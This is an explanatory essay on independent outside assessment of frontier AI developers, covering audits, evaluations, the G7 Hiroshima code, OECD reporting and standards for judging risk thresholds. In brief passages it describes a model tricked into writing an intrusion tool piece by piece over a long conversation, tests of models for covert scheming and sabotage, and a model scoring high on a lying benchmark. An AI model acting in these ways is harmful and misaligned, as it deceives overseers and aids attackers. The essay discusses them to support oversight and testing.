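# Independent third-party assessment of advanced AI developers: who reviews, what they see, and what the rules require

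## What third-party assessment is and why it is proposed

Third-party assessment of AI is a check of an AI system or its developer by a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. Many current proposals would apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Several US laws and bills identify these companies by whether a training run uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process asks developers for independent external testing, and US states have begun to legislate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

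Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's claims about risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the report in August. It covers the company's models as they stood on July 15, including an unreleased one identified only as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from these models to be low. That may well be right, but customers or legislators who doubted it could not test Model 2 themselves, and the company had redacted parts of the public report. They could either take Anthropic's word or look for someone outside the company to whom Anthropic had given access.

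### Who does the checking

The vocabulary for third-party assessment was established in manufacturing long before it was applied to AI. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the organization that provides what is being checked, or that is itself being checked. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who carries out a company's internal audit on its behalf is still doing first-party work, because the company controls the audit.

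A single document can involve both first-party and third-party assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written by Anthropic staff, describes the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. The report and a review of it by two colleagues were first-party work, while a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was third-party.

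Governments are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC count regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they stand in for users, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives government a separate fourth role. AI policy uses the term "third party" more loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, applies "third-party AI assessment" to a range of arrangements. The proposals it surveys include private bodies that certify models and a government office that would approve systems before release. In that wider sense, a government institute testing a model it does not plan to buy is a third party.

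### What each kind of check produces

People often use "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "audit" interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron, and says Heron will not give a novice useful help in breaking into a corporate computer network.

An evaluation measures what Heron can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives it forty practice break-ins, and it completes eleven unaided. Whether eleven is too many is a separate question. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) make the same distinction for ordinary products in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*. Testing yields information about whether a product meets a requirement, and someone else may then use that information to attest that it does.

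In red-teaming, testers attack Heron's safeguards and give Larkfield a list of the methods that got past them. For example, Heron might refuse to write an intrusion tool when asked outright but write it in pieces over a long conversation. A short list could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers were unimaginative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

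An audit compares Larkfield with a requirement set in advance. Suppose Larkfield has promised to run the break-in tests before its staff start using any new model. The auditor reads the logs, interviews the engineers, and finds that Larkfield ran the tests on a version three weeks older than the one the staff received. The auditor then issues a signed report containing that finding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want such audits to verify the company's specific claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to confidential information. They use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

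Certification ends in a statement that Heron meets a named standard. ISO/IEC use the word only for third-party statements and call a company's own statement a declaration. The issuer can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. A more basic obstacle for Heron is that certification requires a standard, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards for this kind of assessment did not yet exist.

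Government testing differs from other forms of assessment in who does it. Officials can run evaluations or red-team a model as other assessors do, but they may also have classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that Larkfield lacks. They might give Larkfield a confidential list of weaknesses to fix before launch. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have worked this way, finding safety issues before release that the developers then addressed.

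### The stages of a model's life

Heron begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Larkfield saves intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse some requests. Once this training is finished, or sometimes while it is still going on, Larkfield's own staff start using Heron to write code and run experiments, which is called internal use. Larkfield may later release Heron to customers, and it continues to update the model after release.

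An AI model can pose risks before it is released. A model used inside its developer may have access to the company's code and to the training of later models, and thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues write that a developer may choose to keep its most dangerous systems in-house, where tests of its public products would miss them.

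Developers manage these dangers through frontier AI frameworks, which are written procedures for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. Several US laws and bills define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical framework as having two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some thresholds concern the pace of research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will have met one of its thresholds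 when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. In the Forum's account, the developer's internal teams carry out both stages. Larkfield sets Heron's thresholds, runs the tests, and judges the results.

### The argument in six premises

The case for bringing in an outsider is a chain, and it helps to lay out the links:

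1. Developers have reasons to judge themselves kindly.
2. A competent and independent reviewer exists.
3. The reviewer can see enough.
4. The review comes early enough to matter.
5. Its findings are reliable.
6. Someone acts on them.

The first premise is the reason to want an outside reviewer. The other five are conditions for the reviewer to do any good, and strength in one doesn't make up for failure in another. For example, a reviewer with excellent access who arrives after the model weights have been stolen can't prevent the theft. A legal mandate doesn't guarantee that the other conditions are met, either. CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT also warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

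### Do developers judge themselves kindly?

A frontier developer decides when its own models are too risky to ship, while also trying to make them more capable, ship them quickly and hold its place in the market. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and say it can lead managers to press safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A commenter quoted by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, called self-certification "a clear conflict of interest". Brundage and colleagues read the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

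These incentives are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone has let them affect a judgement. The best evidence about AI developers themselves comes from cases where an outsider has reviewed a company's risk assessment and compared its own conclusions with the company's. METR has done this several times with Anthropic.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, citing in part a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence,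 including its own tests of the model.

The judgment was closer in the August report, where Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its framework. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed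 the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

Both discrepancies favor the company. But there are only two, and a miscounted survey answer looks more like carelessness than design. METR also accepted the company's overall conclusion both times. Both cases come from a developer that invited the reviewer in, and no such record exists for developers that invite nobody. The episodes support a modest form of the premise, that a developer may read ambiguous evidence generously. In August, the company did so on a question where a less generous reading would have put it at its own threshold. The episodes do not show a developer concealing a danger it knew about.

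A modest form of the argument from bias may be enough, because part of the case for outside assessors does not depend on bias. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the habit in close-knit teams of keeping doubts quiet and explaining warnings away, and to the limits of what a developer can foresee about its own system. Anthropic gives a different reason, saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators who can report their conclusions. Even so, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

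### The reply: developers already have reason to be careful

The strongest objection to the first premise is that it describes only some of a developer's incentives. A company whose model helps to kill people will face lawsuits and lose customers, and it knows the model far better than any outside reviewer could. On this view, the developer has both the motive and the means to assess the model accurately, and an outside review adds cost and delay for little gain.

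Each part of this has some merit, though liability is probably the weakest for these risks. Courts act after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Beyond that point, greater harm doesn't increase what the company stands to lose. The legal standard of care is also unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues note, and some insurers exclude AI-related harm, which removes the higher premiums that careless developers might otherwise have paid before any harm occurred.

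Reputation encourages care only if customers can tell careful companies from careless ones, and often they cannot. A careful developer pays for its precautions, while a rival makes similar claims and spends less. A failure at one company can also damage trust in others. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. A careless firm therefore bears only part of the damage from its own failure. Reputation has even less effect when developers use their systems internally, because no customers are watching.

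The strongest part of the reply is that developers know their own models better than outside reviewers do. That is true, but it addresses a worry about competence, and the premise is about motive. To arrive at 1.97, METR did not need to know Anthropic's models better than Anthropic did, only to have the company's figures and no stake in whether the result was above or below two.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this. In 2025 it argued that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes", because internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist expertise and a fresh perspective. It gives outsiders three functions. In Heron's case, an outsider could confirm Larkfield's work by re-running the break-in tests or checking whether they measure real hacking ability. It could also test robustness by applying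 methods of its own choosing, or supplement Larkfield's team with expertise the company lacks, for instance by designing a test for attacks on power grids. This last function may not be third-party assessment in the ISO/IEC sense, because a specialist who extends the in-house team under Larkfield's control is doing first-party work.

Few advocates of outside review would dispute that it should "complement" internal safety practices, and Brundage and colleagues say that auditing does not replace them. The disagreement is over who decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", describes developers as making that choice, and leaves wider auditing and regulatory compliance out of its paper. If developers judge themselves even a little kindly, the same leniency can affect their decision about whether a model needs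 outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues would remove some of that discretion with standardized terms of engagement that stop a company from shopping around for a favorable auditor.

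## What the G7 Hiroshima Process asks of developers

The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. Generative AI models were spreading rapidly, and the process was meant to give governments a forum for dealing with them together (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

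On September 7, digital ministers from the G7 (2023) met and named ten principles that developers of advanced AI might follow. This list, the first the ministers published, did not mention outside testing. Its first principle was to take safety measures and consider societal risks "prior to deployment". On October 30, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two fuller documents: eleven guiding principles for organizations developing advanced AI systems, and a voluntary code of conduct with eleven matching actions. The first item in each covers the whole of development and includes independent external testing. The other ten range from incident reporting and cybersecurity to watermarking and personal data protection. The leaders called on developers to commit to the code.

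Ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed another set of guiding principles on December 1, with a name that is easy to confuse with October's. These principles are "for all AI actors", including businesses and people who only use AI. The ministers applied the same eleven principles to this wider group where relevant, accepted that only developers could carry out some parts of them, and added a twelfth about digital literacy and sharing information on risks. The December list reprints only the headline of each principle, so it omits the sentence on external testing, which matters much more to a developer like Larkfield than to a hospital that buys Heron.

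### The wording on testing

The first principle in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is to take "appropriate measures throughout the development of advanced AI systems" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. These include "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", combining methods such as red-teaming, and fixes for the problems the testing finds.

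On an ordinary reading, "internal and independent external" means both, so a developer that tests its models only in-house has not done what the sentence describes. "Throughout the development" covers Heron while Larkfield is still training it and while its engineers are using it internally. But the phrase applies to the developer's measures as a whole, of which external testing is only one. Larkfield could therefore run its own tests all through training, bring in outsiders for the last two weeks before launch, and fairly claim to have followed the principle.

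The G7 asked for testing, but not for an audit of whether Larkfield keeps its promises. The closest it came was asking developers to "seek to enable traceability" for the datasets, processes and decisions involved in building a system. Traceability means keeping records good enough to reconstruct what happened, such as which data went into Heron and who approved a change to its training. Since the G7 wanted traceability "in support of such testing", one could argue that outside testers ought to see the records, but the principle gives them no right to do so.

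The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats this passage almost word for word and then adds to it. Developers should document their measures and keep the technical documentation up to date. Testing should happen in secure environments and at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", in particular before deployment. (A checkpoint here is a moment in the process, not a saved copy of the model's weights.)

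The code also lists risks to consider in testing. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The commitment is only a soft one, to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate".

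Two of the code's other actions affect testing. Under the third, developers should publish a report for each significant new release, detailing their evaluations and red-teaming results. They need not publish one for a model they never release, even though the first action applies to it. Under the sixth, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment and limit who can reach them. This is sensible protection against theft, but it also hinders any tester who needs more than black-box access, and the G7 left developers to work out how to reconcile security with that access.

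### What the wording leaves open

Suppose Larkfield sincerely wants to comply. It would still have to answer these questions for itself:

- Independent of whom? The G7 set no rule about who pays the tester, whether the tester may own shares in Larkfield, or whether it may be hoping for more of Larkfield's business.
- With what access? Larkfield could offer a chat window, a version of Heron without its safeguards, or the weights and training records. Any of these would allow some kind of external testing.
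- At which stage? "Several checkpoints" implies more than one round of tests, with at least one before deployment. Outsiders need not take part in every round.
- Against what standard? Testing should help ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 did not define.
- Reported to whom? Larkfield should publish results when it releases a model, and share evaluation reports with others "as appropriate". The tester has no duty to tell anyone except Larkfield, and no right to.

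This vagueness is defensible. The G7 was writing for seven legal systems, and for universities and public bodies as well as companies. It called the code a living document, for organizations to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. A precise text might also have become outdated, given how much models have changed since 2023. But developers with very different arrangements can all claim to satisfy the code.

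### A contractor, a government institute and a bug bounty

If Larkfield hired a security company to attack Heron for four weeks before release, under a contract that forbade the company to publish anything without Larkfield's consent, the arrangement would pass on a generous reading of "independent". The contractor is external and the timing is right. Payment alone can't disqualify it, since companies routinely pay their financial auditors. The secrecy clause doesn't breach the code, because the G7 asked developers to publish results and made no provision for testers to do so. But if Larkfield chose the attacks and edited the findings, the contractor would effectively be part of Larkfield's own team, and its work would be first-party in the ISO/IEC sense.

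Real arrangements can come close to this one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that results from its red-teaming period were under nondisclosure agreements or required prior approval (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Evaluators could publish independently after OpenAI had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, but it showed evaluators any summary of their findings before publishing it.

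A government institute most easily qualifies as independent because it is outside the company and doesn't depend on the company's fees. It still has to see the right model in time, and its independence won't make up for the delay if Larkfield hands over Heron a week after launch. A government may also have reasons to go easy on a national champion, which the code doesn't address.

A public bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds a flaw in a released product, does not satisfy the first action. The G7 mentioned bounties under the second action, which concerns vulnerabilities after deployment. Bounty hunters may well be more independent than the contractor, since they, rather than Larkfield, choose their targets. But they start after release, usually see only what customers see, and don't work in a secure test environment. A private bounty on an unreleased version of Heron, run under controlled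 conditions, would have a much stronger case for satisfying the first action, because it would amount to red-teaming paid by results.

### The OECD questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to finding a way to monitor the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, took on the job. Twenty organizations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The OECD opened the finished version in February 2025. It has 39 mostly open-ended questions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

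Only a few of these questions concern outside testing. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks how the organization tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" and when, "if at all", testing takes place in secure environments. The most direct question is whether the organization uses "external independent expertise" to identify, assess and evaluate risks, and if so how.

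"Expertise" is a broader word than the code's "testing". A biologist who spends an afternoon helping Larkfield write test questions has supplied external expertise without testing anything. The broader word has the advantage of covering useful work that isn't testing. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then asked outside assessors to criticize its methods and results, because repeating the work would have taken so many resources. But no question in the 2025 version covers who paid the outsiders, what they could see, or whether they were free to publish. The OECD also left "unreasonable risks" undefined and asked each developer to supply its own definition.

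According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check only that a reporting organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not "assess or verify the substance" of the answers. Organizations must report every year and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge.

### What four developers reported

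Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) in the first wave of April 2025. Their answers about the role of outsiders differ a good deal.

OpenAI was the most specific about who its testers were and when they worked. More than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before launch. They had access for several months to versions from different stages of training and safety work, which is close to what "throughout the development" seems to mean. OpenAI also named the US and UK government institutes, METR, and Apollo Research as testers. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI said it published such findings "where possible and relevant".

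Google didn't name its outside testers, but it said more about their independence. For its Gemini 1.5 model, outside groups including "a government body" designed their own methods. Some worked on the tests full-time and others for a day or two a week. They reported to Google's internal team and governance groups. Google also counted its vulnerability rewards program as external red-teaming. The code treats bounties as a post-deployment measure, but Google's claim to have used external testers doesn't depend on the program, because the outside groups also tested the model.

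Microsoft wrote that pre-deployment evaluations of its most capable models involve qualified external experts "as appropriate". Much of the outside help it described was advice, such as writing test prompts or refining definitions of a risk. For its highest-risk systems, it relied on its own AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams but still part of Microsoft, so its work is internal testing under the code.

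Anthropic gave almost no answers on the page itself and, for nearly every question about testing, directed readers to a section of its website. There, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes testing with external experts on topics covered by its usage policy, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. Such a certificate is a third-party check of the management system and doesn't establish what any particular Claude model can do.

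These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies' practices. Anthropic wrote the least in 2025, but by 2026 it was showing METR unpublished figures behind its risk reports. OpenAI wrote in detail about its testers, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised its "strong external testing", but OpenAI's survey answers show how much control it had kept over publication. The same index credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, which the 2025 questionnaire had no specific question about.

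All four companies filed again in the second round. The OECD's *Browse Reports* lists 31 reports published on October 2, 2026, and four more in November. By then the OECD had introduced a streamlined version of the questionnaire, which IT-Online describes as aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. Many of the new participants build on or use other companies' models. Meta and xAI, which both train frontier models, appear in neither round.

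### How the Seoul commitments compare

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies including these four made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. In these assessments, they would consider the results of external evaluations as appropriate, for example by independent third-party evaluators or their home governments. They also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments, if at all.

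The Seoul commitments are clearer than the Hiroshima code in some respects. A government institute plainly counts as an external evaluator, and training is explicitly a stage for assessment. The companies also made the promises in their own names, whereas the code began as a request from governments. But the Seoul commitments are arguably weaker on external testing. The G7 included it among the measures a developer should take, while the companies at Seoul promised to consider the results where appropriate, which a company could do without commissioning any tests.

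### What a voluntary text can enforce

The Hiroshima code is voluntary, and no one can fine a developer for ignoring it. The reporting system's only formal penalty is removal from the OECD's web page of participants. An organization can be removed for failing to report on time, giving information it does not believe to be true, or acting in a way that doesn't match its report. But OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, so someone else would have to discover a mismatch and bring it to them. The OECD's rules also state that being listed on the page does not certify compliance.

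When a company publishes its report, a journalist or former employee can compare it with what the company did, and a regulator might be able to treat a false statement as consumer deception. Customers could have even more influence. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate buyers count a good report in a company's favor when they award contracts. Writing a report may also help the companies themselves. Some told the OECD that it had clarified who was responsible for what, according to its *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

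The process works only if the reports are specific enough to be proved wrong. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programs but rarely gave measurements, and often didn't separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. The researchers recommend that reports identify which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Better comparisons between reports would also help, since careful companies get little credit without some comparison. But participants strongly objected to any ranking because it could punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a gap would look worse than one that avoids mentioning it.

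CAIDP has urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, and the European Union now has binding rules for the most capable models. The Hiroshima code alone is limited because its reports usually describe a company rather than a model. Of the 24 reports, 13 covered company-wide practice and only one focused mainly on specific models. Larkfield could truthfully report that it uses independent experts where appropriate, decide that Heron was not such a case, and stay listed on the OECD's page.

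## What the reviewer measures against

The G7 left "unreasonable risks" undefined, so a reviewer still needs a standard to measure Larkfield against, and the right one depends on the question. In a compliance audit, the reviewer asks whether Larkfield did what the law or its own framework requires. In an adequacy assessment, the reviewer asks whether Larkfield's measures are good enough, whatever its framework says. In an evaluation, the reviewer tests how dangerous Heron itself is. The three are easy to confuse because each can end in a reassuring report from an outsider.

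### What evidence answers each question

A compliance auditor mostly needs access to records and staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether the promised processes exist. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, shows what people do day to day. Technical evidence includes system logs and test results. An auditor who read only Larkfield's board minutes might learn that the board had approved a testing rule, but not that an engineer skipped the test in March.

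The auditor also has to turn the company's promises into something checkable. Grading each promise as written takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can break its promises down into controls, which are specific steps that either happened or didn't. Larkfield's promise to run break-in tests before staff use a new model might become two controls: a named engineer signs the results, and the model stays locked until she does. The auditor then checks a random sample of controls. Homewood and colleagues also describe grading each process on a five-level maturity scale, which is common in software development but takes a lot of effort to set up.

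To assess adequacy, the reviewer also needs the reasoning behind the framework: which attackers Larkfield had in mind, why it set the danger threshold where it did, and whether its tests could detect the ability it worries about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close to this kind of assessment by scoring companies' published frameworks against outside criteria. But a reviewer can judge from a published framework only whether the plan is good, not whether the company carries it out.

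An evaluator needs the model, a set of tasks and the computing power to run them. Even a simple result, such as Heron breaking into eleven of forty networks, is imprecise. If the forty were a random sample of the networks that matter, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that Heron's true success rate was between about 16% and 43%.

### A faithful company with a weak framework

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model completes at least 36 of the 40 break-ins. Larkfield runs the tests on the right version of Heron, before any staff use it, and records the results honestly. Heron completes 11, so Larkfield releases it without extra safeguards.

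A compliance auditor would be right to pass Larkfield. An outside evaluator might give Heron better tools and more attempts, and get 17. That would be worth knowing, but 17 is still far below 36, and the evaluator has no basis for calling it too many.

An adequacy assessor would ask why Larkfield chose 36. Larkfield may have chosen it because a professional penetration tester completes about that many. But Larkfield's stated worry is that Heron could help novices, and a novice working alone might complete one. By that standard, eleven is already a great deal of help, and Larkfield fails. The assessor could also reach the opposite conclusion, for example if all eleven networks had old flaws that free tools already exploit.

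Conversely, a more cautious company might set its threshold at two break-ins and promise to retest within a day of every update, but once take three days. It would fail a compliance audit that Larkfield passed, even though it protected its customers and the public better.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is an example of both problems. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. A compliance auditor could have challenged that argument. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, and the auditor would have had to accept it. MASK puts models under pressure to lie, so its scores don't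 show how often they lie in ordinary use, but an adequacy assessor could still ask why the threshold should be 50%.

### Where a standard of adequacy could come from

The nearest source of a standard is the developer's own framework. Companies use these documents to argue that their practices keep risk acceptable, so an assessor can find that a threshold of 36 doesn't serve Larkfield's stated purpose. Larkfield would have little ground to object, because it chose that purpose. But this works only when the purpose is specific. If the purpose is to "keep risk acceptable" and Larkfield decides what is acceptable, the assessor has no independent standard to apply.

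A reviewer can compare a developer's policy with industry practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. If most of Larkfield's rivals would add safeguards at ten break-ins, Larkfield should have to explain why it waits for 36. But a whole industry can be lax. Homewood and colleagues cite Meta and OpenAI as companies that define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. Under that definition, one company's careless release can loosen the standard for others.

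Technical standards bodies could draw on long experience in other industries. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, compares developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. General standards like these mostly prescribe a process, such as giving each risk an owner and reviewing it regularly, so Larkfield could follow every step and still arrive at 36.

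A regulator could instead set a minimum. Gallagher points to financial accounting as a precedent, where a nonprofit board writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and no public company writes the rules for its own audit. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would define the outcomes it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. But any official minimum can go out of date. For example, a rule about forty practice break-ins would be useless once every new model completed all forty. The policy researcher Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

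### Weighing benefits against risks

Another possible standard is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. It is appealing because it is close to what the public wants to know, and regulators already approve drugs with serious side effects on this basis. But AI reviewers lack the kind of trial data that drug regulators have on both benefits and risks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron would bring its users $2 billion of benefit a year, and that the catastrophe to avoid is a cyberattack costing $50 billion. On expected value alone, releasing Heron is worthwhile if it causes fewer than one such attack every 25 years, since $50 billion spread over 25 years is $2 billion a year. An assessor might estimate the actual rate like this:

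- Each year, 200 people seriously try to use Heron for a major attack.
- Of these, 5% get past its refusals, which leaves ten.
- Each of the ten has a 1% chance of breaking into a critical system that would have been out of reach without Heron. That makes 0.1 break-ins a year.
- One in ten of these break-ins causes the $50 billion catastrophe, which makes 0.01 catastrophes a year.

At one catastrophe a century, the expected cost is $500 million a year, and Heron passes comfortably. But if the last three estimates are each too low by a factor of three, the rate is 27 times higher, or about one catastrophe every four years, and the expected cost is $13.5 billion a year. If they are each too high by the same factor, the expected cost is less than $20 million a year.

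A threefold error is modest for figures like these. Red-teaming gives some idea of how many people would get past Heron's refusals, and the break-in tests give some evidence of what those people could then do. No laboratory test can measure how many people will try, or how often an intrusion will turn into a disaster, and there is no record of similar catastrophes to count. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers' frameworks typically do not.

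The calculation can still be useful. It shows which estimates the decision depends on, and for a weak model the benefits might exceed the risks under any plausible assumptions. But two competent assessors could reach opposite answers about a model near the frontier from the same test results.

### Is compliance all that anyone can check?

Supporters of compliance audits can argue that an auditor can establish whether Larkfield tested the right version of Heron, and that a second auditor with the same records should agree. Nobody can yet promise that auditors would agree on whether 36 is too high. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the compliance standard in Illinois's new audit law partly on these grounds, calling it relatively modest at a time when safety benchmarks "remain contested and elusive". Technology trade groups thought even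 this was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Unlike the Illinois law, the proposed federal FRONTIER Act includes an adequacy standard.

Critics reply that compliance audits reward weak frameworks. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it to satisfy a California law that requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, just before the law took effect. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against it, because it "was designed to be easy to pass". That motive is Gallagher's inference, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A developer that promises to pause at 36 break-ins runs much less risk of a public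 finding that it broke its word than one that promises to pause at ten.

Strict promises can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

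One defense of compliance audits is that they expose vague promises. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which is true whether or not the company consults anyone. They suggest that reviewers identify commitments that need defining more precisely, and say when they can't determine whether a company has complied. If an auditor published a list of fifteen uncheckable promises every year, Larkfield would have a reason to fix them, and legislators would know where a minimum standard was missing.

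This works well for vague criteria but not for weak ones. "Thirty-six out of forty" is clear, so the auditor would have nothing to flag, even if the criterion is weak.

Compliance is also less objective than its supporters suggest. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework, but argued that the wording was ambiguous. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, yet Google told Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, that its existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. In both cases,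 an auditor would have had to interpret the rules.

Outsiders can also assess adequacy. METR partly did so in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, though each review ended in a reasoned opinion, not a pass or fail. For now, it is probably most sensible for auditors to give a firm finding on compliance and a separate, explained opinion on whether the thresholds make sense. Brundage and colleagues want a similar combination, in which auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry, and could choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's.

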